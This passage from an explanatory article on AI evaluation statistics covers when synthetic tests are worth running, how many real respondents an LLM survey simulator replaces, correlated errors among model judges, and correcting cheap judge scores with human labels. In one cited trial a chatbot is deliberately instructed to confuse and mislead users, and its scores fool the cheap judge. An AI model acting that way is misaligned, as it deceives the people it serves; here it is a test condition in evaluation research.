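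The same mistake does no harm when the team starts from an 8% chance that the model is bad. The team would release that model without any test, so the results can only change its decision by leading it to hold the model back. Even at a true detection rate of 20%, the test prevents 16 bad releases per thousand models and blocks 92 good ones, for a gain of 0.68. Overrating a test's ability to detect faults is dangerous mainly when a pass leads the team to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

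A team can include its doubt about a test in the calculation. Suppose it thinks the detection rate is equally likely to be 90% or 20%. Releasing the riskier model after a pass is then worth only 0.9. If the team could find out the true rate first, it would follow the test at 90% and ignore it at 20%, and its expected value would be 3.1. Finding out the rate is therefore worth about 2.2, even though it doesn't show whether this particular model is bad. Some of the best uses of real-world evidence may be to check synthetic tests that a team will use many times.

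Statisticians have found similar failures in experimental design. Callahan and Catanach (2026), in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, show that when the experimenter's model of the data is wrong, the designs that rank as most informative can amplify bias into confident, incorrect conclusions. Designs that target the decision instead of information can have the same problem. In experiments reported in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, 2026), such designs quickly reached high confidence in decisions that hidden effects could overturn. Harikumar proposes choosing data that make the decision stable under the worst plausible hidden effects.

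Kornemann (2026) proves in *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners* that adding good evidence doesn't always repair the damage from evidence that people misread. In a version of one of the paper's examples with round numbers, two shares each return 10%. An investor has one source that reports the first share's return and another that reports the average of the two. Both are accurate, but the investor wrongly thinks that both inflate the first share's return by a quarter, and so concludes that the shares return 8% and 10%. A third source, which the investor understands perfectly, then shows that the two returns add up to 20%. The investor's estimates add up to only 18%, so the investor revises them to 7.9% and 12.1%, the pair that adds up to 20% and best fits the first two sources as the investor misreads them. Both estimates are now further from the truth, even though the investor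 knows the correct total.

Kornemann finds that this can happen however small the original misreading is, provided the investor is trying to learn more than one quantity. With a single quantity, more evidence of this kind does no harm. An oversight team could have the same problem if it wrongly discounted a simulated test of refund requests and then bought a real study that reported only the overall failure rate. The study would be accurate, but it might lead the team to blame the wrong part of the product. A real study that reports refund failures separately would be safer to buy.

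### When a fixed rule makes the decision

Good's theorem also assumes that whoever sees the evidence is free to choose the best action. Many organizations instead follow a fixed rule, such as the shop's 3% limit on mishandled refund requests.

In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) study when better evidence is sure not to hurt if someone applies a fixed rule to it. For rules that depend only on the probabilities after the evidence is in, they find that better evidence never hurts, whatever the experiments, if and only if the expected loss under the rule is a concave function of the probability that the model is bad. On a graph, this means that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes above it.

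Suppose a committee releases a model only if the chance that it is bad is below 5%, although the true break-even point is 9.1%. It releases a model with a 4% chance of being bad, which is worth 5.6 on average. Now someone collects evidence that will move the 4% to either 2% or 6%, with equal probability. At 2% the committee releases the model, which is worth 7.8. At 6% it holds back a model that would have been worth 3.4, and gets nothing. The evidence lowers the average from 5.6 to 3.9, even though it is accurate and everyone understands it, because the loss curve jumps at 5% and the evidence moves some cases above that threshold.

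Such rules can be reasonable, and a committee may be right not to let a developer choose whichever action the developer thinks best. But anyone planning a study for a committee should take its rule into account. In one of Iqbal and Rainforth's simulations, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods before a skeptical customer decides whether to accept it. The customer suspects four of the batch's 16 zones and wants to be at least 80% sure. A planning method that considered only the manufacturer's doubts made 15% of its first five inspections in those zones and stopped once the manufacturer was satisfied. The customer accepted fewer than 1% of the batches. A method that planned for the customer made 96% of its first five inspections there, inspected for longer and had losses 36% below those of the best alternative. Similarly, a developer may find a synthetic test convincing after years of working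 with it, but an outside evaluator who has never seen it checked against real users may not. For that evaluator, the real trial could be the only study worth running.

### Guessing the inputs

One objection is that nobody can say whether the chance of a bad model is 8% or 4%, or whether the loss from a bad release is 100 or 1,000. For a new kind of AI system, there may be few comparable cases to count. The people harmed would also be different from those who profit, and they may disagree about how to measure harm and profit on one scale. Bickel, who works in decision analysis, concedes that the difficult assessments the method requires greatly limit its use.

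Guessing the value of evidence directly can produce large errors, even in a problem with only a few inputs. Bickel describes an oil company that can drill a well or walk away with nothing. It expects to make $10 million from the well, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. For a company that cares only about average profit, Bickel's formula values the survey at $0.83 million. Someone who assumed that a correlation of 0.5 made the survey half as good as perfect information would value it at $1.98 million, more than twice as much and about what it costs. If the correlation were a quarter higher, at 0.625, the survey would be worth $1.50 million, or 80% more than at 0.5.

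The usual reply to the objection is sensitivity analysis, which means redoing the calculation with different inputs to see whether the choice changes. For the release example, varying the chance that the model is bad gives:

| Chance the model is bad | Best choice without a test | Perfect information | Real trial | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | Release | 3.00 | 1.73 | 0.53 |
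| 8% | Release | 8.00 | 6.28 | 3.08 |
| 9.1% | Either | 9.09 | 7.27 | 3.64 |
| 15% | Hold back | 8.50 | 6.15 | 0.15 |
| 30% | Hold back | 7.00 | 3.30 | 0 |
| 50% | Hold back | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |

All three kinds of evidence are worth most at the break-even point, where the team has no preference between releasing the model and holding it back. If the initial chance that the model is bad is 1% or 50%, even the real trial is worth nothing, because the team is too sure of its choice for a test with these error rates to change it. The synthetic test is useful over a much narrower range than the real trial. At 15% it has almost no value, because a pass still leaves about a 9% chance that the model is bad.

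Suppose the real trial costs 2 and the synthetic test costs almost nothing. The trial is then the better choice if the chance of a bad model is between 5% and about 37%, so a team unsure whether the chance is 8% or 20% can choose a test without settling the question. The size of the harm can also be uncertain. If the chance is 8%, the trial is the better choice for any harm between about 63 and 785. Suppose a product team puts the harm at 70 and a safety team puts it at 700. Without a test, the product team would release the model and the safety team would hold it back. But both should want the real trial, and both should be willing to release the model if it passes and hold it back if it fails.

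Some uncertainty is harder to handle this way. Good thought that probabilities with an upper and a lower value were more fundamental than single numbers, but he used single numbers for simplicity. Ahmed and Salow mention that he later worried that the theorem about free evidence may not hold for such imprecise probabilities. If the range of plausible inputs includes the point where the best purchase changes, a team can use sensitivity analysis to see what it disagrees about, but not to decide what to buy.

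The test's reliability is the input most likely to cause this trouble. For the model with a 15% chance of being bad, releasing after a pass is better than holding back only if the test detects at least 49% of bad models. A team that has never compared its simulated users with real ones might reasonably put the detection rate anywhere from 20% to 90%. Running the test again on the same model won't narrow that range, because a good model will probably pass, and so will a bad one whose fault the test can't reveal. The team needs cases where it knows from real use whether something went wrong, so it can see how many of the failures the synthetic test would have found.

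## How many real observations a simulation replaces

A team that knows the real results for some cases can run its simulation on the same cases and measure its error. That error is in percentage points, which are hard to weigh against the price of a study. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) convert this error into an equivalent sample size, the number of real observations that would be as accurate on average. Their experiments use opinion surveys because there are plenty of real answers to check against, but the arithmetic works for any share or rate.

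### From error to respondents

Suppose a pollster asks n randomly chosen people a yes-or-no question. As with the shop's real conversations, the share who say yes is off only by chance, so its mean squared error is V/n, where p is the true share and V = p(1 − p) is the variance of one person's answer. Let G be a simulator's mean squared error over many questions of the same sort, with V averaged over those questions too. The simulator is as accurate as r people if G = V/r, so its equivalent sample size is

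r = V/G

For example, the shop's refund agent had a true failure rate of 4%, so V is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. A million simulated conversations gave an estimate of 2% with almost no scatter. The gap from the true rate is 0.02, so G is 0.02² = 0.0004, and r is 0.0384 / 0.0004 = 96. A hundred simulated conversations have more scatter and are worth about 64 real ones. The shop could have had 400 real conversations instead.

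A team can also use both kinds of evidence. Let x̄ be the share among n real respondents and c the simulator's prediction. The simplest way to pool them is to treat c as the average answer of w extra people:

estimate = (n·x̄ + w·c) / (n + w)

If the team chose its respondents independently of the simulator, their sampling error averages zero whatever the simulator's error is. The cross term therefore disappears when we square the total error and average it:

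mean squared error = (n²·V/n + w²·V/r) / (n + w)² = V·(n + w²/r) / (n + w)²

This is smallest when w = r, where it equals V/(n + r). The respondents and the simulator together are then worth n + r respondents.

The strongest model in the study had an r of 23 on older surveys. For a question that splits 60 to 40, and on which the simulator's error is typical, pooling has these effects:

| Real respondents | Worth with the simulator | Weight on the simulator | Typical error without it | Typical error with it |
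|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 82% | 21.9 points | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 123 | 19% | 4.9 points | 4.4 points |

The simulator replaces 23 interviews in both rows, but it cuts the error by more than half in one and by only a tenth in the other. It is most useful to a team that can collect very few real observations.

The team has to estimate r from earlier questions, but the estimate can be rough. Pooling beats ignoring the simulator for any weight up to 2r, and even a weight of 3r raises the mean squared error by at most 12.5%. When Bang and colleagues estimated r from other surveys, their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 2.03 times the correct value. Pooling still beat using the real respondents alone in all 128 combinations of model and dataset, with 5, 20 or 100 respondents.

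### Sixteen models

The study covered sixteen language models from six developers. Each model read a description of a population and a question with its answer options. Without searching the web, it then estimated what percentage of that population chose each option. The 961 older questions came from seven survey programs, such as the US General Social Survey and Afrobarometer. Models may have seen those results in training, so the study also included 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after training had ended.

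| Source of the prediction | Worth on older surveys | Worth on new polls |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 4 | 5 |
| Weakest model | 6 | 7 |
| Strongest model (Claude Fable 5.2) | 23 | 49 |
| All sixteen models combined | 25 | 50 |
| Sum of the sixteen separate values | 207 | 331 |

Guessing that every option is equally popular is worth four respondents, so the weakest models add very little beyond that. On the older surveys, another population's real answers to the same question were worth ten respondents, more than any of the five open models.

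Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better, so the higher scores on them don't show that the models predict new opinions better than old ones. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth only 17 respondents on Afrobarometer. It was worth 345 on the 21 General Social Survey questions, which suggests it had memorized some of the answers.

One of the study's smaller tests is closer to AI evaluation. Twelve models predicted which of four AI responses people would prefer on 130 prompts, each judged by at least 26 people. Each model was worth between 5 and 14 human annotators, and all twelve together were worth 16.

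These numbers will probably rise. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, studied 85 models trained with increasing amounts of computation and 35 larger ones. Most predictions of opinions and behavior improved steadily with scale, but more slowly for populations with little presence in English web text. Larger models were no better than smaller ones at reproducing some human biases, such as risk aversion, even after extra training on those tasks. This matters for oversight because simulated customers that lack a human bias are of little use for studying the mistakes it causes.

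### Why more models add so little

Suppose two models have the same mean squared error G, and their errors on the same question have correlation ρ. The average of their predictions has a mean squared error of G(1 + ρ)/2, so adding the second model multiplies the worth by

2/(1 + ρ)

Adding a second model doubles the number of real observations a simulation replaces if the two models' errors are unrelated, and raises it by 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Pairs of GPT and Claude models of similar strength had correlations between 0.68 and 0.81 and gained 5% to 15%. Across all 120 possible pairs, the median gain was 2.7%, about what a team gets by asking one model twice.

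Adding more models helps only up to a limit. The average of k equally good models has a mean squared error of G(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, which approaches ρG as k grows, so the group can never be worth more than r/ρ. Bang and colleagues prove a version of this limit for models of unequal quality, which applies to any weighted average without negative weights. For their models, the limit is 31 respondents on older surveys and 57 on new polls. They suspect that the models learned from much the same public record and are missing the same information.

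Panels of model judges have the same problem. Researchers usually measure a panel's worth in independent judges of similar quality, rather than in real people. A panel of k judges is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not have raised that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

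More accurate judges can be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of responses with known preferences. On a general set, each model was right about 92% of the time, but together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety comparisons, their accuracy fell to about 71%, and they were still equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

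Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In the survey experiments, when the best model missed a share by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured shared errors across six simulators, 60 questions and 12 countries. All six simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and comparing them with one another cannot reveal that shared part. Disagreement is a somewhat better warning sign. Zerhoudi used it to pick out the 20% of comparisons between countries that most needed human checking. Among comparisons with enough data to judge, setting those aside lowered the share that were off by more than ten points from 64% to 55%, so most of the remaining ones were still off by that much.

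In principle, shared errors affect comparisons between groups less than they affect estimates for a single group. In Zerhoudi's data, about two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it canceled when one country was subtracted from another. The average error was only modestly lower for a difference between two countries (16.6 points) than for a single country's share (19.9 points).

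Models can also get the differences wrong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models answer as individual people with given demographic traits. The models exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. In at least half the cases, they misidentified the group that held a view most strongly. A developer who hopes that simulator bias will cancel out between two versions of a product should therefore check a few such differences against real data.

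### Using real answers as anchors

The correlation that makes a second model nearly useless can make a real answer very valuable. Suppose a simulator predicts that 55% of young people and 46% of all adults approve of a policy, and a survey finds that the true figure for all adults is 40%. If the simulator overestimated both groups for the same reason, a better estimate for young people is 40 + (55 − 46) = 49%. This method is called anchoring. If the two errors are equally large and have correlation ρ, the new mean squared error is 2(1 − ρ)G, so anchoring multiplies the simulator's worth by

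1/(2(1 − ρ))

| Correlation between the two errors | Effect of a second model | Effect of a real anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 2.0 | × 0.5 |
| 0.5 | × 1.3 | × 1.0 |
| 0.8 | × 1.1 | × 2.5 |
| 0.9 | × 1.05 | × 5.0 |

ρ is the correlation between two models on the same question when a second model is used, and between one model's errors on two related questions when an anchor is used. Anchoring makes the estimate worse if the latter correlation is below 0.5.

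Zerhoudi tested a similar correction by measuring the simulators' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracting it from their predictions for five others. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Corrections taken from unrelated questions raised the error to 24.6 points, so the real answers have to be relevant to the question being predicted.

Bang and colleagues tested anchors on 246 questions from a weekly US poll that also reports results for twenty groups, such as women or Republicans. For a typical group, using the overall result as the estimate was as accurate as polling 15 members of that group, and Claude Fable 5.2's unaided prediction was as accurate as polling 27. Anchoring that prediction on the overall result raised the equivalent number to 116. Putting the overall result in the model's prompt and asking again instead raised it to 163.

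Real answers to other questions also helped. For the whole population, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was worth 31 respondents, and combining it with twelve other models added 1.5. Showing it real results from three other questions in the same survey added 7, and showing it half the survey added 19. In a comparison on four of the five weekly reports, the model was worth 30 respondents unaided, 31 with answers from other pollsters in the same week, 33 with the previous week's report and 54 with answers from the same survey, so recent news was not the main reason for the gain. The gain was largest when the prompt included a closely related item, such as the rating of another politician.

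A team still does better to ask people every question than to leave half the questions to the model. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking every question and pooling the answers with Claude Fable 5.2's was worth 81 respondents, compared with 72 for asking 100 people half the questions and letting the model infer the rest.

A recent survey was the best substitute for a new one. For 44 questions that the weekly poll repeated, typically after 12 days, the earlier result alone was worth 286 respondents. Unaided models were worth between 18 and 86 respondents, and pooling any of them with the earlier result added at most 1% to its worth. When models were given the earlier result and its date, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 390 respondents, but no other model improved on the earlier result by more than chance could explain. Older results were worth less. On the General Social Survey,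 answers from 2016 and 2018 were worth 75 respondents when used to predict answers from 2021 and 2022.

An AI developer could try the same approach by adding the simulated difference between the old and new models to the old model's real failure rate. If the simulator is wrong about both models in the same way, this estimate could be much more accurate than the simulated rate for the new model alone, but the survey results don't show whether it is. The new model may fail in ways that the old one never did, which would lower the correlation between the simulator's errors on the two models and could make the estimate less accurate than the simulated rate alone.

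### A stricter question about the same error

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, instead try to report a range that contains the true answer 95% of the time, using only simulated responses. With too few responses, the range is too wide to be useful, and with too many, it narrows around the wrong answer. In their example, the true share is 40% and the simulator's is 60%, and a range based on about 18 or more responses misses the true share.

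The method uses questions with known real answers to find the largest number of simulated responses at which the ranges estimated from them still contain the truth often enough. It widens the ranges by a fixed factor and later divides that factor out. The result can be read as the size of a hidden group of people inside the model. If the group has 58 people, even a million simulated responses would reveal only what those 58 people think. GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on US opinion questions. All eight models were worth about 20 people or fewer on whether students would answer school mathematics questions correctly.

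The two measures treat large errors differently. The equivalent sample size depends on the average squared error, while the measure from Huang and colleagues depends on a high percentile of the squared error, adjusted for how much the answers vary. Bang and colleagues applied a simplified version of Huang's measure to their sixteen models. The simplified measure was about half of r with the 97.5th percentile, almost equal to r with the 95th and about twice r with the 90th, and it ranked the models in nearly the same order as r.

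The two measures can still give different results. Suppose one simulator is off by 10 points on every question, while another is off by 5 points on 98% of questions and by 61 points on the other 2%. Their mean squared errors are almost equal, so they have nearly the same r. But the second simulator scores about four times as high on the percentile measure, because its 61-point errors fall beyond the percentile. A range that is right 95% of the time can therefore leave out the very errors an overseer worries about. The percentile measure comes with a guarantee, provided the new question resembles the old ones, whereas r is more convenient for deciding how many real observations to buy.

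*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) uses the term "equivalent sample size" differently, to mean the number of real training examples a conventional statistical model needs to predict individual outcomes as well as a language model does. The estimates range from about 20 examples for hourly wages to about 600 for homeownership. These figures are not comparable with an r of 23.

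### What an average leaves out

An r of 23 applies to a whole class of questions. Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as 59 or more respondents on half of the questions, but the tenth it predicted worst accounted for 51% of its total squared error, and r does not identify those questions. It also covers only the overall shares. The models that Chen and colleagues tested reproduced those shares fairly well when asked for percentages, but predicted individual people's answers no better than a table of what people with the same traits usually say.

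Serious safety failures are also rarer than most survey answers, and rarity inflates r. If the true failure rate is p, a simulator that always reports zero has a squared error of p², so r is p(1 − p)/p², or about 1/p. At the shop's 4% failure rate, this useless simulator would replace 24 real conversations, slightly more than the number of respondents the best language model replaced on the older surveys. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, it would replace about 10,000.

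Pooling would then be harmful, because a team with 10,000 real conversations would give the simulator equal weight and report half the failure rate it had observed. This reduces squared error because the real sample is so noisy, but squared error treats understating a risk as no worse than overstating it by the same amount. A team that loses ten times as much from releasing a bad model as it gains from releasing a good one needs to know how many known failures the simulator detects, which r doesn't measure.

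## Dividing a budget between cheap and costly ratings

Pooling a simulator's estimate with real observations reduces scatter but adds some of the simulator's bias. A team can avoid this tradeoff if the cheap source rates individual cases, as a model judge does with real chats. People can then rate some of the same cases, measure the judge's average error, and subtract it.

Suppose the shop has 10,000 real chats in which customers asked its agent for a refund. A model judge reads all of them and marks 7% as mishandled. Staff then review 500 chats picked at random. The judge marked 36 of these as mishandled, but the staff find 21. The difference is 15 chats in 500, so the judge's rate on this sample is 3 percentage points too high. Subtracting 3 points from 7% gives an estimate of 4%. The 500 reviewed chats are a calibration sample, a small set of real observations that a team uses to measure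 and correct the error of a synthetic source.

Statisticians have called this method prediction-powered inference since 2023, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) points to an equivalent method from 2018. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because randomly chosen chats give an unbiased estimate of the judge's average error. But a bad judge's differences from the staff vary so much from chat to chat that 500 chats give only a rough estimate of that average.

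### How many human ratings to buy

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to split a budget between the two kinds of rating. They write the estimate as

estimate = (1/T) · Σ [G + (H − G) · ξ/π]

The sum runs over T items. For each item, G is the cheap rating and H is the costly one. ξ is 1 if the team buys the costly rating and 0 if it doesn't, and π is the probability of buying it. Dividing by π makes the reviewed items also represent those that nobody reviewed. If π is 5%, the difference between H and G for each reviewed item counts 20 times.

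In the simplest plan, every item has the same probability p of getting a costly rating. The error and the expected cost are then

mean squared error = [Var(H) − MSE + MSE/p] / T

cost = T · (c_h · p + c_g)

Var(H) is the variance of the costly ratings across items, and MSE is the average squared difference between an item's two ratings. The prices of one costly and one cheap rating are c_h and c_g. A lower p lets the team rate more items for the same money, but it leaves fewer items with both ratings for measuring the judge's error.

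For a fixed budget, the error is proportional to the bracket in the first formula times the bracket in the second. Multiplying them out leaves two terms that depend on p. One, c_h · p · (Var(H) − MSE), grows with p, and the other, c_g · MSE/p, shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best sampling rate:

p = √[(c_g/c_h) · MSE/(Var(H) − MSE)]

This holds if MSE is less than c_h/(c_h + c_g) times Var(H). Otherwise the best p is 1, so people should rate every item and the team should drop the judge.

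For yes-or-no ratings, MSE is the share of items on which the judge and the human disagree. If people answer yes half the time, Var(H) is 0.25. The table assumes that a human rating costs $5 and a judge rating costs 5 cents, a cost ratio of 0.01, and that the team has $5,000.

| Plan | Best p | Items covered | Human ratings | Typical error | Squared error relative to humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
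| Humans alone | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 100% |
| With a judge that disagrees on 5% of items (MSE 0.05) | 5% | 16,667 | 833 | 0.8 points | 29% |
| With a judge that disagrees on 20% of items (MSE 0.20) | 20% | 4,762 | 952 | 1.5 points | 88% |

A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time reduces the squared error by only 12% here. Making it free would not help much, because the ratio can't fall below MSE/Var(H), which is 80% for this judge and 20% for the better one. The remaining uncertainty is about the judge's error, and only more human ratings can reduce it.

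The team can get more out of the weaker judge by replacing its yes/no verdicts with probabilities. If 80% of the items it marks yes and 20% of the items it marks no are really yes, the team can enter 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0. This lowers the judge's MSE from 0.20 to 0.16, and the squared error falls from 88% to 74% of the figure for humans alone.

This adjustment matters most when failures are uncommon. At the shop's 4% failure rate, Var(H) is 0.0384. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both good and mishandled chats has an MSE of 0.05, so by the condition above its raw verdicts are useless. Only 44% of the chats it flags were actually mishandled. If the shop instead enters 0.44 for each flagged chat and 0.002 for each of the others, the same judge reduces the squared error to 71% of what human ratings alone would give.

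Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human reviews a study with judge ratings needs to be as precise as one with n* reviews and no judge. However many judge ratings the study adds, it needs at least n*(1 − R²) human reviews, where R² is the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, the minimum is 60. With 2,000 judge ratings the study needs 65 human reviews, so adding more judge ratings would save at most five reviews.

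### Sending doubtful cases to people

An AI judge's mistakes are usually concentrated in certain kinds of cases. Kim cites a study in which agreement between experts and models on 21 aspects of empathic communication ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewing every kind of case at the same rate wastes human effort on the kinds the judge gets right.

Active sampling sends people more of the items that the judge is likely to get wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best probability of human review for an item is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 1. Dividing the correction from each human review by that item's probability of review keeps the estimate unbiased, even though people see an unrepresentative set of items.

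Suppose the judge that disagrees with people on 5% of items is wrong on 1% of the easy items, which make up 90% of the total, and on 41% of the hard ones. The best plan sends 2.2% of the easy items and 14.3% of the hard ones to people. Its squared error is 16% of what human ratings alone would give for the same money, compared with 29% when every item is equally likely to be reviewed.

The gain is smaller when errors are less concentrated. In one of Kim's examples, the judge predicts human ratings well for half of the items (R² of 0.8) and poorly for the rest (0.3). The best split needs 94 human reviews, whereas a uniform rate needs about 101. A poor split, with 150 reviews where the judge is reliable and 45 where it isn't, needs 195 to reach the same precision.

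Angelopoulos and colleagues tried active sampling on 1,073 comparisons between answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The cheap ratings came from a small model, and each costly rating was the majority verdict from ten evaluations by a larger model. To estimate GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of 5 points, they needed about 40% of the budget that costly ratings alone would have required. On a question-answering dataset with human ratings, the cheap ratings still helped, but active sampling did little better than sampling at a uniform rate.

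The difficulty is predicting where the judge will be wrong. In the 40% result, the settings came from earlier comparisons between other models. A team without such data has to start by buying costly ratings for every item in an initial batch, which was 200 items in the study. The study also used the judge's uncertainty to predict its errors, and a version given the true errors often did much better.

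The judge's high-confidence mistakes are the worrying ones for oversight. If the judge rates a harmful reply as fine with high confidence, active sampling might give that reply a 1% chance of review. Reviewers usually won't see it, and if they do, it counts 100 times and the estimate jumps. The estimate is right on average over many repeated samples, but a team bases its decision on just one. A minimum review rate for every kind of case makes these jumps smaller but gives up some of the savings.

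### Judges no better than the model they judge

The savings are most limited for new models that may be better than any available judge, which is where overseers would like them most. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can save more than half of the human labels. Their result applies to yes-or-no scores, such as correct or incorrect and safe or unsafe.

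The savings depend on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. Even with unlimited free judgments, the team still needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the labels it would need without the judge, so it saves more than half of them only if ρ² is above one half.

Counting errors shows why a weak judge can't reach that. Suppose the model gets 100 out of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge makes at least 100 mistakes in grading them. If the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, it must also raise at least 100 false alarms. If it catches only 50, the 50 it misses count as mistakes, and it must also raise at least 50 false alarms. Either way, at most half of its flags are correct. As long as the judge does better than chance, ρ² can't exceed the share of its flags that are correct times the share of wrong answers that it flags. The first share is at most one half and the second is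 at most one, so ρ² is at most one half.

The limit is also optimistic. With exactly 100 grading mistakes, a judge that flags every wrong answer has a ρ² of 0.44, and one that flags half of them has a ρ² of 0.20. In experiments on a test of general knowledge and a set of chat questions, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings above half, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

This limit gets harder to beat as the system gets safer. To save more than half of the labels for an agent that mishandles 4% of requests, a judge has to be wrong on fewer than 4% of all requests. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies, the judge has to be right on more than 99.9% of replies.

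Without any correction, a weak judge can also reverse a ranking. If a model is right wherever the judge is right and on some other questions too, the judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the model scores lower the more of them it gets right. Even a judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can be biased by 5 points in either direction, and the best models often differ by less than that.

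### A trial with five chatbots

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this kind of correction on 4,961 prompts that people typed into Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. Five chatbots answered every prompt: a standard version of the Llama 3.3 model, a copy of it with a different random seed, a larger Llama model, one with a modified instruction, and one instructed to confuse and mislead the user.

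A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored all the answers. A larger one, GPT-5, also scored them, at about 16 times the price. Landesberg and Narayan treated GPT-5's scores as the truth and called them the "oracle". For a random sample of the standard chatbot's answers, they compared the two scores and fitted a curve that converts a cheap score into the expected costly one. The best version also accounted for the answer's length, because model judges tend to favor long answers.

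A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. Intervals from the raw cheap scores contained it in 0 out of 50, because thousands of scores had narrowed them around the wrong value. Converting the scores but treating the conversion curve as exact raised the rate to only 15% to 52%. The rate reached about 95% when the intervals also allowed for uncertainty in the curve and corrected its remaining bias. With costly scores for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of chatbot pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of scoring everything with GPT-5. Across all the sample sizes and shares of costly scores tested, it ranked an average of 94% of pairs correctly.

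The conversion curve came from the standard chatbot, so it could be wrong for the others even though they answered the same prompts. Landesberg and Narayan check this by buying costly scores for each new chatbot, and recommend 50 to 200. If the curve still holds, the average difference between the costly scores and the converted ones should be about zero. Three chatbots passed, but the misleading one failed because its converted scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. AI developers face the same problem with every release, since a correction based on the old model's answers may not suit the new model's.

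Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because errors in opposite directions for two groups of users can cancel in the average, and a small sample can miss a modest shift. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, a sample of 100 will clearly show a shift of 0.31 but will usually miss one of 0.02.

Landesberg and Narayan also derive a rule for dividing the budget between n cheap scores and m costly ones:

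m/n = √(c_S/c_Y) · √(σ²_cal/σ²_eval)

Here c_S and c_Y are the prices of a cheap and a costly score. Estimating the conversion curve contributes σ²_cal/m to the variance, and having a limited number of answers contributes σ²_eval/n. This is essentially the rule for p in different notation, with σ²_cal in place of MSE and σ²_eval in place of Var(H) − MSE.

With 1,000 answers and 50 costly scores, about 90% of the variance came from the curve, so σ²_cal/σ²_eval is 0.45. The best share of answers to give costly scores is then √0.064 × √0.45, or about 17%, whereas the study used 5%. For the same money, it could have covered 488 answers and bought costly scores for 83 of them, which would have reduced the variance by about a quarter. A team can check its own split without the formula by comparing the share of the variance due to the curve with the share of the budget spent on costly scores. The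 two shares are equal at the best split, but in this study they were 90% and 44%.

The trial shows that the statistics work, but GPT-5 supplied the "true" scores and the two models may share errors, so it doesn't show that the corrected scores match what people think. A second experiment avoids this problem by using programming tasks, where automatic tests determine whether the code works. Correction reduced the typical error by 32% with test results for 10% of the samples, and by 60% with results for 25%. GPT-4o mini also failed the check when it judged its own code.

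### Testing against a fixed limit

A release rule may not need an exact failure rate, only good evidence that the rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit on real failures into a limit on the judge's flags. If the judge flags a share TPR of the failures and a share FPR of everything else, a true failure rate α produces a flag rate of

FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

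If a judge flags 90% of mishandled chats and 5% of the rest, it will flag 7.55% of chats from an agent at the shop's limit of 3% mishandled. But the shop knows the 90% and the 5% only from its calibration sample, so the test uses a lower flag rate as its limit to allow for errors in both. Suppose staff have reviewed 500 chats and found 15 mishandled, and the judge has read 10,000 others. To keep the chance of passing an agent that mishandles 3% of chats down to 5%, the shop has to require a flag rate below about 5.9%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 1.0%.

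Ignoring the judge would be better in this case. With 500 human reviews alone, the shop could accept an agent that mishandled up to 8 chats, or 1.6%, at the same risk. The judge does badly because nearly all chats are good. An error of one percentage point in its false-alarm rate therefore shifts the flag rate about as much as one more failure per hundred chats would. Feng and colleagues map out which combinations of error rates make a judge worth using. They acknowledge that prediction-powered inference often detects a safe model more reliably than their test, but they prefer a method that shows the judge's two error rates explicitly.

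### Real robots and their simulated twins

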